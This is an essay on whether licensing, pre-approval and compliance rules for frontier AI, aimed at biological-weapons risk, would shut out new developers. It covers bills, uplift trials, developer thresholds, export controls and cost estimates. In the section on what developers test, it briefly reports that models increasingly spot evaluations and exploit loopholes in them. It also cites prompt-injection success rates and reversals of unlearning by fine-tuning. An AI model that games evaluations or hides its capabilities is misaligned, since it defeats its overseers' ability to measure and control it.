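In practice, though, the department might still be able to delay a release. The bill doesn't say when a developer has participated enough or how quickly the department must finish its tests. If officials kept asking for more material, a cautious developer would probably wait rather than risk fines of at least $1 million a day. A *Review* of the bill (2025) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News noted that the bill grants no power of regulatory oversight, but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into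 an active one. The bill itself would require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment.

Neither bill has become law. AGORA lists the 2024 bill as defunct, and Congress had not enacted the 2025 bill when AGORA collected its text in February 2026.

### The case for a veto

The main argument for pre-approval is that a developer unsure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to convince an official before releasing it. In its *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the Future of Life Institute proposed that licensing should put "the burden of proving suitability for deployment" on developers. Delaying a safe model costs money and postpones its benefits, but releasing a dangerous one by mistake could contribute to an epidemic, and most of the victims would have had no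 say in the decision.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, thought that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They suggested either an authority that could punish violations or a licence for deployment, and perhaps for development too. They also warned that regulators could go too far and stifle innovation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, added that governments tend to act only after a disaster. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher worried mainly about superintelligent systems escaping human control, but they thought approval could also reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse.

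Some supporters would require approval well before release. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) considers separate licences for data centres, training and deployment, because a thief could steal a dangerous model before its developer had asked to release it. This makes sense for security, but a newcomer would need several approvals instead of one, some of them before it had anything to sell. Smith accepts that excessive burdens could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies".

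Supporters and their critics also partly agree about speed. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Mark and Scher think courts would probably uphold an approval system if Congress created one, but fear that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

### Unenforceable and concentrating at once?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against allowing only licensed companies to build state-of-the-art models. They say that malicious developers would ignore the rule. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but they would have to monitor more data centres as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimate that training Falcon,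 then one of the most capable open-source language models, would cost less than $1 million. They conclude that licensing would delay the risks by a few years at most.

They also argue that a market with only a few licence holders would create risks of its own. If thousands of applications rely on the same model, they share its security flaws. They would prefer a wide range of academics, companies and non-profit groups to develop and evaluate advanced models.

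Licensing could be impossible to enforce and still leave the market to a few firms, because a licence mostly restrains people who intend to obey the law. A start-up that needs investors and business customers can't ignore a ban on release, but a criminal group can if it can afford to train a model or can get one that somebody else has trained.

The argument about falling costs is less damaging to a rule that applies only above 10^26 operations, as the rules in both Senate bills do. Cheaper hardware lets more firms reach that threshold, and officials would have to review their models. Better algorithms let firms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a newcomer could eventually match an older frontier model without needing approval. That would be good for competition but bad for safety, since a model can become capable of helping with biological weapons while staying below the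 threshold. The 2024 bill tries to address this by having the Secretary of Commerce recommend a new definition to Congress, if one is needed, at least every two years.

A delay of a few years could also be very valuable if people used the time to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, even though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing can't keep a capability scarce forever.

Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* argues that officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful model than rejecting a safe one. Everyone will know whom to blame if an approved model causes harm, but hardly anyone will notice if an official turns away a company that would have built something safe and wonderful. The essay also predicts that investors will avoid companies that might not get a licence, and that established firms will handle the bureaucracy better than start-ups. It offers no data for these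 predictions, but the point about blame is especially strong for biological weapons, where a mistaken approval could be disastrous.

### Could approval help an unknown firm?

However, official approval might help new companies enter the market by reassuring customers who may hesitate to buy from a company they have never heard of. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) presents a model of how this could happen.

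A firm in the model has a product whose quality nobody knows exactly. It can pay for up to two tests, each of which ends in a visible success or failure, before it applies for approval or gives up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm does. Suppose the firm's existing knowledge is worth ten trials with four successes, so the product's expected quality is 4/10, or 0.40, and the regulator wants at least 0.41. (In the full model, the regulator is also unsure how much the firm already knows, which this example ignores.)

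Without a regulator, the firm would launch the product immediately, because tests cost money and any sale earns it something. With a regulator, it has to run a test. If the test succeeds, the expected quality rises to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the firm gets approval. If it fails, the expected quality falls to 4/11, or about 0.36, so the firm must give up or pay for a second test.

The veto therefore produces information that the firm would not otherwise have paid for, and it keeps some of the worst products off the market. Buyers can be more certain about the products that remain, so in the model they buy more and switch more readily to better ones. Carpenter and colleagues report the same result in the published version, *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (2010). If the result held for AI, approval could weaken the brand loyalty that delays new firms in McAfee, Mialon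 and Williams's model.

However, the result doesn't show that approval helps newcomers on balance. The model has only one firm at the regulatory stage, so Carpenter and colleagues can't compare an unknown company with an incumbent. They also say they leave out some of the costs of approval. And an incumbent's products would carry the same official approval, so the newcomer would gain more than the incumbent only if customers had trusted it less to begin with.

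The model is also difficult to apply to biological misuse. Clinical trials help people find out whether a drug will harm them, which they want to know before taking it. But people who buy an AI model to write software mostly want to know how well it does that. Learning that it won't help a terrorist make a pathogen tells them very little about its quality, even though it matters a great deal to everyone else. Developers and officials would probably also keep the details of biological tests secret, so customers might learn only that the AI model had been cleared.

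Some buyers would still care about approval. A bank or a government department might refuse to use an unfamiliar company's model unless somebody credible had checked it for serious dangers, if only to avoid embarrassment later. Approval could therefore let a start-up sell to customers it couldn't win by itself.

But a certificate could do the same thing without a veto. The economics paper *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* treats a licence as a minimum standard and a certificate as a form of required disclosure. Most earlier research favoured certificates because they inform customers without excluding skilled people who fail to get a licence. According to the paper, certificates also reduce competition, though by less than licences do. A start-up with a good model and no reputation would probably still prefer a certificate to a licence, since it could sell to customers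 who didn't require a certificate while it waited for the result.

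## Can a test of biological risk give a clear pass or fail?

In Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff's model of approval, every test ends in a visible success or failure, and the regulator has a fixed standard. If biological tests of AI models worked like that, a pre-approval rule would be fairly mild. A developer could run the test itself, see whether its model passed, and budget accordingly. The regulator would have little to do except check the result.

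If the tests don't give a clear answer and no published standard settles the matter, an official has to weigh the evidence and decide whether to allow, restrict or refuse a release. This discretion worsens the entry condition for a developer in three ways. Approval becomes less certain (a lower p), officials may ask for more evidence (a higher d), and a careful developer will run extra tests beforehand in case they do (a higher F).

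### What developers test

Sets of questions provide the cheapest evidence. SecureBio, an outside evaluator that has assessed OpenAI's models, uses questions that range from general biology to practical troubleshooting, and grades the longer answers against a written rubric. Developers also give models longer research tasks on a computer. These tests produce a score, and anyone with the same materials can repeat them.

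A test can give a pass or fail only after somebody decides how high a score is dangerous. A model that answers expert questions well may be useful mainly to experts, who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. The tests are also becoming less reliable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

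In expert red-teaming, biologists and other specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help an attacker. This is closer to real misuse than a quiz is, but the result is an opinion, and few people are qualified to give one.

Uplift trials directly measure how much a model helps people by randomly assigning them to work with or without it and comparing how well they do. These trials are the closest match to the uplift test that the 2024 Senate bill calls for. Many early trials only asked people to write plans, and writing a good plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out. Testing whether they can takes a laboratory, many volunteers and several weeks.

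### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Seventy-six could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

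Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Only nine people succeeded in total, so this is weak evidence that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

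The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or even been a small hindrance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, another sign of modest help, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

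Suppose a regulator had decided in advance that a model fails if it doubles a novice's chance of success. The regulator couldn't have passed or failed the models on this evidence, because both 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling) are well inside the interval. A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but by the standard formula, it would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. The bigger trial would still cover only novices, and attackers with some training might get more out of a model.

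The models were also out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. If an approval rule required a similar trial for every model, the laboratory work alone would take about two months, long enough to eliminate nearly all of the hypothetical entrant's expected gain.

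### How laboratories decide now

Developers have had to make release decisions without clear test results. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models, could not rule out that they might help people create biological weapons, and added stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did so by classifying models as "High" capability in biology, which triggers extra safeguards, without waiting for proof that they belonged at that level. A later OpenAI model that specialises in biology had test results that met the High threshold but fell below "Critical", the next level up, according to its system card, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

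Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help develop new ones, which takes much rarer expertise. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Both of these findings are judgements. On CB-1, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to give this kind of help. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the same month, it wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes the threshold. On CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who worked with Opus 5.5. They found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific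 literature, and made errors that users without the right expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't replace scarce human specialists.

That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looks at the public evidence behind a similar finding. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but note that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimate that the humans used for comparison in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. Anthropic hadn't disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

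The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to describe help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new version describes a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher bar. A company can change its own policy in this way, but a developer facing a legal test would need the regulator to change the standard.

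Established laboratories can also save effort by comparing a new model with their earlier ones. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, it ran only automated tests for CB-1 because the model wasn't at the frontier. It then concluded that Haiku 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2 because its more capable models don't. This inference is reasonable, and forbidding it would be wasteful. However, a company with only one model has no earlier results to compare it with. It could compare its scores on public question sets with those of other companies' models, but those companies don't publish everything their experts found. If officials accepted this kind of comparison, an incumbent's second and third models would be easier to clear than an entrant's first.

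### What would an official do with "cannot rule out"?

An official who received a result of "cannot rule out" could refuse the release, allow it, allow it with conditions, or ask for more tests. The evidence doesn't determine which is correct, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The official would have to refuse the release if the law requires the developer to prove that its model is safe, but approve it if the official has to prove that the model is dangerous.

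The Future of Life Institute wanted to put this burden on developers. Its proposal, if applied strictly to capability alone, would probably have kept every recent frontier model off the market, since Anthropic isn't confident either way about any of them. Putting the burden on officials has the opposite problem. As a gentic.news article about CB-2 argues, weak measurement creates a bias towards finding that a model has "not crossed" a threshold. The article suggests adding intermediate warning levels so that doubtful results would lead to more caution.

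The Hong trial shows that an expensive test can still leave a lot of uncertainty. If an official asked for more tests, a small firm could spend months producing evidence and end up with another wide interval. An official who expects the blame if an approved model causes harm would still be tempted to ask, and more testing may seem like a sensible compromise.

Developers have mostly dealt with inconclusive tests by assuming the worst and adding safeguards. Anthropic put extra biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 even though it had concluded that the model didn't reach CB-2, so the finding made less practical difference than it might seem. A law could take the same approach by stating in advance that officials will treat a model as dangerous if tests can't show otherwise, and that the developer may then release it with specified safeguards. The science would be just as uncertain, but officials would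 have much less discretion, and a new firm would know which safeguards to build.

In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued that little was known about what makes a model dangerous in biology, and that governments should focus on physical bottlenecks such as DNA synthesis instead. Its complaint about measurement has held up fairly well, but its doubt that language models alone would help much has not. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card from June 2026, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and describes the finding that the model stayed below CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models.

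### Two ways to pass

A developer could satisfy a safety standard by showing either that its model lacks the dangerous capability or that safeguards stop people from using that capability. Anthropic relies on safeguards for its most capable models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable has additional filters and is open to the public, while Anthropic offers Mythos only through trusted-access programmes and a security product.

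Safeguards are probably easier to test than capabilities, because testers can attack them repeatedly and count how often the attacks succeed. Test results can also improve quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, using inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time. On a more recent benchmark, Anthropic found that the success rate within 15 tries fell from 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7% for Haiku 5.5, and was 1% for Opus 5.5. That benchmark covers attackers who hide instructions in material such as emails and web pages, so it doesn't show how well the models resist a user who wants help with a pathogen.

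An official would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable when a single success could matter a great deal. The tests can also be incomplete. SecureBio didn't systematically try to get past the safeguards on the OpenAI models it assessed, and said it was unsure whether those safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user.

An open-weight developer can't rely on safeguards. Filters and account checks run on the developer's own servers, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, because users can retrain it. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but according to Bengio and colleagues, others have reversed this by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Removing harmful material from the training data seems to work better, but developers can't easily be sure they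 have found all of it in such large datasets, and the model may become less useful for legitimate work.

The open-weight developer therefore has to show that the capability is absent, which is hard to do with the available tests. Suppose a rule treats a model as dangerous whenever tests cannot rule out the capability, and then requires safeguards. A closed developer could add filters and release its model, but an open-weight developer with an identical model couldn't release it, whatever the company's size. Subsidised testing wouldn't change this, because the results could still be inconclusive.

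This could matter a lot for competition. Bengio and colleagues found that the capabilities of open-weight models were less than a year behind those of the leading closed models, so they give both customers and attackers a real alternative. If a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, keeping its weights private is worth losing some competition. It is harder to decide what to do about a model that is probably harmless but whose developer can't prove it.

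The choice of baseline can make this case even harder. The baseline in the 2024 Senate bill leaves out help from existing frontier models. Suppose three open-weight frontier models were already available and a newcomer wanted to release a fourth that was no more capable. The fourth model would add almost nothing to the help an attacker could already get, but officials would measure its uplift as if the other three didn't exist.

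### Can testing itself break the law?

Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a developer could violate American export-control law while testing its model for biological risk in good faith, even if nothing leaves the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled information with a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American tester who showed certain results to a Canadian colleague in the same office could therefore need a licence.

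Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department's rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and they let companies share some biological information with people from 43 countries, including most Western allies, without a licence. The State Department's rules cover military technology and require authorisation for almost any sharing of controlled information about biological agents, even with British or Canadian experts. Both exclude information that is already public, but that exclusion generally wouldn't cover a company's confidential test results. Just Security argues that both definitions depend on what the information is for, so it makes no difference whether a person or a machine produced it.

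A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes laboratories to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say a developer must therefore delay its release, lose some of the best experts by using only American testers, or risk civil and criminal penalties. They also worry that researchers may fear prosecution for getting a model to describe how to make a weapon, because the law bars American citizens from assisting in the design of one. They think good-faith testing shouldn't count as assistance, but want the government to say so explicitly.

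They don't cite any case in which the government has punished a developer for such tests, so the danger may be mostly theoretical. But OpenAI considered it serious enough to raise with the White House in October 2025, when it asked for general authorisations to replace individual licences. Export controls can also encourage testing, because a developer might also be responsible for the export if its released model gave controlled information to foreign users.

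Bloomfield and colleagues don't discuss small firms separately, but the burden would probably be heavier for them. Both departments can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated sharing with named people. A large laboratory with export lawyers and a regular team of testers can apply once and use the authorisation for many models. A new company without specialist counsel might not learn about the rule until it was about to hire a British evaluator for its first model. A month's wait at that point would halve the hypothetical entrant's expected gain. If it used only American testers instead, it might have weaker evidence to show the official.

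Under SB 53, a developer worried about a particular test could leave it out. A pre-approval rule with compulsory tests would remove that option, and the developer might need one government department's permission to produce the evidence that another demanded. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance, guaranteed response times and a narrow exemption for approved organisations. Legislators could add all three to an approval rule, but if the exemption covered only organisations already on an approved list, a newcomer would have to make one more application.

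## How much does compliance cost, and which firms does it keep out?

In the entry condition, F is everything a developer spends to obey a rule, from lawyers' time to laboratory experiments. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates administrative costs, such as producing paperwork, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. For biological misuse rules, F consists mainly of the costs of writing documents, testing models for biological risk, building safeguards, and paying auditors.

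Some of this spending would happen anyway. If a company would have run a biological test without any law, a law that requires the same test adds nothing to its costs.

| Cost | Would a large laboratory pay it without a law? | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and model reports | Mostly yes | One framework per company, one report per model |
| Biological evaluations | Yes, but it chooses which ones | With every new model |
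| Safeguards | Yes, for models it considers dangerous | Building them is mostly a one-off cost, and running them costs more as use grows |
| Independent audits | Mostly no | Every year under Illinois law |

Writing safety documents is the clearest example of a compliance cost that companies already bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safety frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations use. In a letter reproduced by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), supporters of SB 53 called its requirements for large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A newcomer has no framework yet, but it can read a dozen published ones, so its first draft should cost less than the earliest ones did.

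Biological evaluations vary far more in price. Running a set of questions on a new model costs little once the questions exist, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks. A trial large enough to reliably detect a doubling of a novice's chance of success would need about 500 people. Paying them $25 an hour for eight full-time weeks would cost $4 million, before laboratory space, materials or supervisors. If officials required such a trial for every model, a developer would have to pay for a new one each time.

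Large laboratories also build safeguards without being told to, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5. Designing a filter is a fixed compliance cost, but the cost of running it on every conversation grows with use.

Of the things a law might require, audits are the most likely to be new to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends audits in which outsiders assess a developer's systems and practices and verify its safety claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". A developer would therefore have to pay for staff time and security as well as the auditor's fee. There is no reliable price for such an audit because very few developers have bought one. According to the international report, there are no standardised external audits of safety frameworks.

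Even a law that only copies existing practice burdens companies by making them less flexible. A laboratory that is short of money can drop a voluntary test next year, but not a compulsory one. Keeping laboratories from dropping tests is also much of the reason for having the law.

When a law copies practices that incumbents already follow, it can cost a large laboratory almost nothing extra while a newcomer pays the full cost of adopting them. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by exempting companies with low revenue from the framework requirement.

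The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that this chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". If so, even the largest laboratories would have to do extra work. Companies can refuse to sign the Code, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns that other ways of showing compliance may be more burdensome and take longer. It estimates that the safety chapter applies to 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

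### The published estimates

The closest thing to an official American figure for compliance costs comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies would have told the department every quarter about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. The department would then have sent them questions covering safety tests, including any that looked at whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from an answer, and seven days to clarify it.

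In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all of them were well-resourced.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, or 333 hours each. A California cost assessment that Rinehart also examines uses a rate of $100.61 an hour for lawyers. At that rate, the work would cost each company about $34,000 a year.

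The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the department that the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, suggested that compliance could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. None was a neutral or especially well-placed source, since the associations represent the companies that would have to report, and Pundi X doesn't build frontier models.

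The figure of 333 hours is probably too low because it divides the total by 15, the most companies that the department thought might have to report. If only five had reported, the average would have been 1,000 hours. The estimate also covered only the time needed to answer the department's survey. The survey asked for the results of safety tests, but the estimate left out the much larger cost of running them.

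To get better numbers, Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate how many hours the Commerce rule would take in its first year. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He concludes from these and similar exercises that official estimates are systematically too low.

This is weak evidence, as Rinehart partly acknowledges when he calls all the estimates "heroic". For the Commerce rule, one estimate is below the official average, one is slightly above it, and only Claude's is far higher. No company had complied, so the models had no compliance records to work from. The estimates vary fourfold depending on the chatbot, so they are of little use to legislators.

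Official estimates have a poor record too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 200 paperwork estimates the office examined, it found that one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors ran in both directions, they are a reason to distrust such figures in general, but not to assume that the true cost is always higher.

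Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used the same method for New York's RAISE Act. The models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or the work of roughly half to one and a third full-time employees, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He gave them the June 2025 version of the bill, which by his account required regular independent audits and barred developers from deploying unreasonably risky models. New York later amended the act to resemble SB 53, so these estimates are for a stricter law than the current one.

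There appears to be no published estimate of what developers will pay to comply with SB 53, the Illinois law or the EU Code. California did estimate its own costs. The Senate Rules Committee's analysis estimated that the Department of Justice would spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, and Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* reported that the department was seeking $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funds. Taxpayers bear these costs, which are a poor guide to what a developer spends.

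Better evidence may take a while. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, New York won't start enforcing the RAISE Act until January 2027. Illinois doesn't require its first audits until 2028.

The closest estimate from another kind of law is for AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* used four language models to estimate that compliance would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. The bill would have covered a vast range of ordinary business software, so the estimate is useful only as a rough guide to scale.

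There is no evidence in these figures that paperwork alone would cost a frontier developer tens of millions of dollars. Even Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act comes to about $1.1 million at the highest hourly rate in his cost article ($395, for contract software engineers). An assumed F of $2 million is therefore fairly generous for a transparency-only rule. It would cover some outside evaluations, but not a large laboratory trial.

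### What $2 million does to different firms

Without refusals or delays, a firm's expected gain is the value of its launch minus K and F. The table compares the hypothetical entrant with the thin-margin company described earlier and a much smaller firm.

| Firm | Development cost (K) | Value of launch (R) | Gain with no rule | Gain when F is $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical entrant | $200 million | $300 million | $100 million | $98 million |
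| Entrant with a thin margin | $200 million | $205 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Small firm | $5 million | $8 million | $3 million | $1 million |

The rule would barely affect the hypothetical entrant. The small firm loses two-thirds of its gain, and it would stay out if F rose above $3 million. Margins matter as well as size. The thin-margin entrant spends forty times as much on development as the small firm, yet it still loses 40% of its gain.

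An established laboratory with five models could also spread part of the $2 million across them. If half the money paid for a framework and other company-wide work, and half for reports and tests on one model, the laboratory would pay $6 million for five models, or $1.2 million each. A newcomer with one model would pay the full $2 million. The established laboratory would therefore pay $800,000 less per model, which is very small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

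The small firm in the table wouldn't be covered by SB 53, whatever its revenue, because it falls below the law's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. O'Keefe and Frazier report that a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million when policymakers first proposed the threshold in 2023. The firm can spend only $5 million, so at that price it wouldn't be a frontier developer.

### What the $500 million revenue line does

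The revenue threshold helps a different company, one that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but hasn't sold much yet, such as the hypothetical entrant. The entrant avoids most of F until it earns more than $500 million a year, when $2 million would be at most 0.4% of its revenue. Under the original SB 53 threshold of $100 million, the same cost could have been up to 2% of revenue.

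Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A compliance cost of $2 million is very unlikely to drive companies like these out of business.

For now, the revenue line does little for competition. It saves the hypothetical entrant up to $2 million out of an expected gain of $100 million, which would change the decision only of an entrant with a very thin margin. But it is likely to matter more as computing becomes cheaper. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the price of such a training run fell to $5 million, the small firm would become a frontier developer, and only the revenue line would protect it from the full cost.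 SB 1047 would instead have dealt with falling prices by covering only models that passed the computing threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train.

SB 53 still places some duties on smaller frontier developers, mainly to provide a short report with each model and to report critical safety incidents. Supporters told legislators that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies". That is true of companies below the computing threshold but slightly exaggerated for small companies above it.

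Writing an incident report could take less than a day, because it needs only basic facts. Detecting incidents could cost more, since a company may need monitoring software and someone to answer alerts at the weekend. Illinois has followed New York in setting a 72-hour deadline for reports. New York exempts accredited universities when they are doing academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

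The main objection to the revenue line is that a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that an earlier version of New York's bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. It would have applied to laboratories with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. New York then adopted California's revenue line, so an independent laboratory can now raise billions of dollars and train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon without having to publish a safety framework.

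Exempting a company that can spend $200 million on a model seems a poor trade. Such a company can nearly always find $2 million to explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, so the exemption adds little competition. It would be better to exempt companies that spend little. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold based on a company's annual spending on AI research and development or on computing. If legislators set it at $100 million, the rules would apply to an entrant spending $200 million but not to a small firm, even after computing became cheaper.

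They also warn that thresholds based on training operations could create compliance costs of their own. It isn't obvious whether a developer should count a training run that failed and restarted, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept a model below the threshold. Regulators might respond by auditing training records, which would cost companies and regulators money without making any model safer.

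A company might limit its sales to stay below $500 million, but the incentive is weak. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, an extra $10 million of sales earns it $2 million. Holding back would therefore pay only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $510 million. A company whose sales double every year would grow through that range in about ten days. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the threshold brought heavier duties, as it has in American securities law.

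### When disclosure is expensive

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is a good test of whether disclosure is always cheap. The US Congress passed it after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. Companies are exempt from the auditor's examination if their public float, the value of the shares that outsiders hold, is below $75 million.

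Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied how companies behave around thresholds like this one. If crossing a threshold is expensive, there should be more companies just below it than the rest of the distribution would predict, and a gap just above it. The size of the excess shows how much companies will give up to avoid the rules. This method doesn't rely on companies to report their compliance costs, which helps when they have a reason to exaggerate.

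Ewens and colleagues found significant crowding of companies at several thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. From this they estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median American public company 4.1% of its market value, or about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The rules discouraged private companies from going public more than they drove existing public companies off the public markets, as one would expect of a barrier to entry. But they explained only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies, the study concluded.

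A law can leave every business decision to the company and still be expensive. Sarbanes–Oxley makes companies build systems of internal control and, above the threshold, pay someone to check them, so most of the expense probably doesn't come from publishing a document. That makes the estimate a better warning about the annual audits in Illinois than about the reports in SB 53, though it also covers disclosure and governance rules outside the act.

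The percentage itself doesn't carry over to AI, because financial controls have to track a company's transactions, while a safety framework covers a few severe risks. Crowding may also reflect managers' dislike of scrutiny, not only the money they save. As an illustration, though, if F were 4.1% of the $300 million value of the hypothetical entrant's launch, or $12.3 million, the expected gain would fall to about $88 million. That company would still enter, but the thin-margin entrant wouldn't.

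A private company can often avoid public-company rules by staying private and raising money from other investors. To avoid a safety law, a frontier developer may have to use less computing power, give up sales or stop offering its model in the state, any of which could damage its main business. AI developers are therefore less likely to avoid the rules unless the duties become much heavier.

### When customers drop small suppliers

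The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, shows how a rule can hurt small firms through their customers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They recorded which of these suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

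In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase occurred among suppliers that use personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

The overall changes in the use of suppliers and in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the law's effect from other changes that year, but a sudden drop in the week enforcement began is hard to explain without the law.

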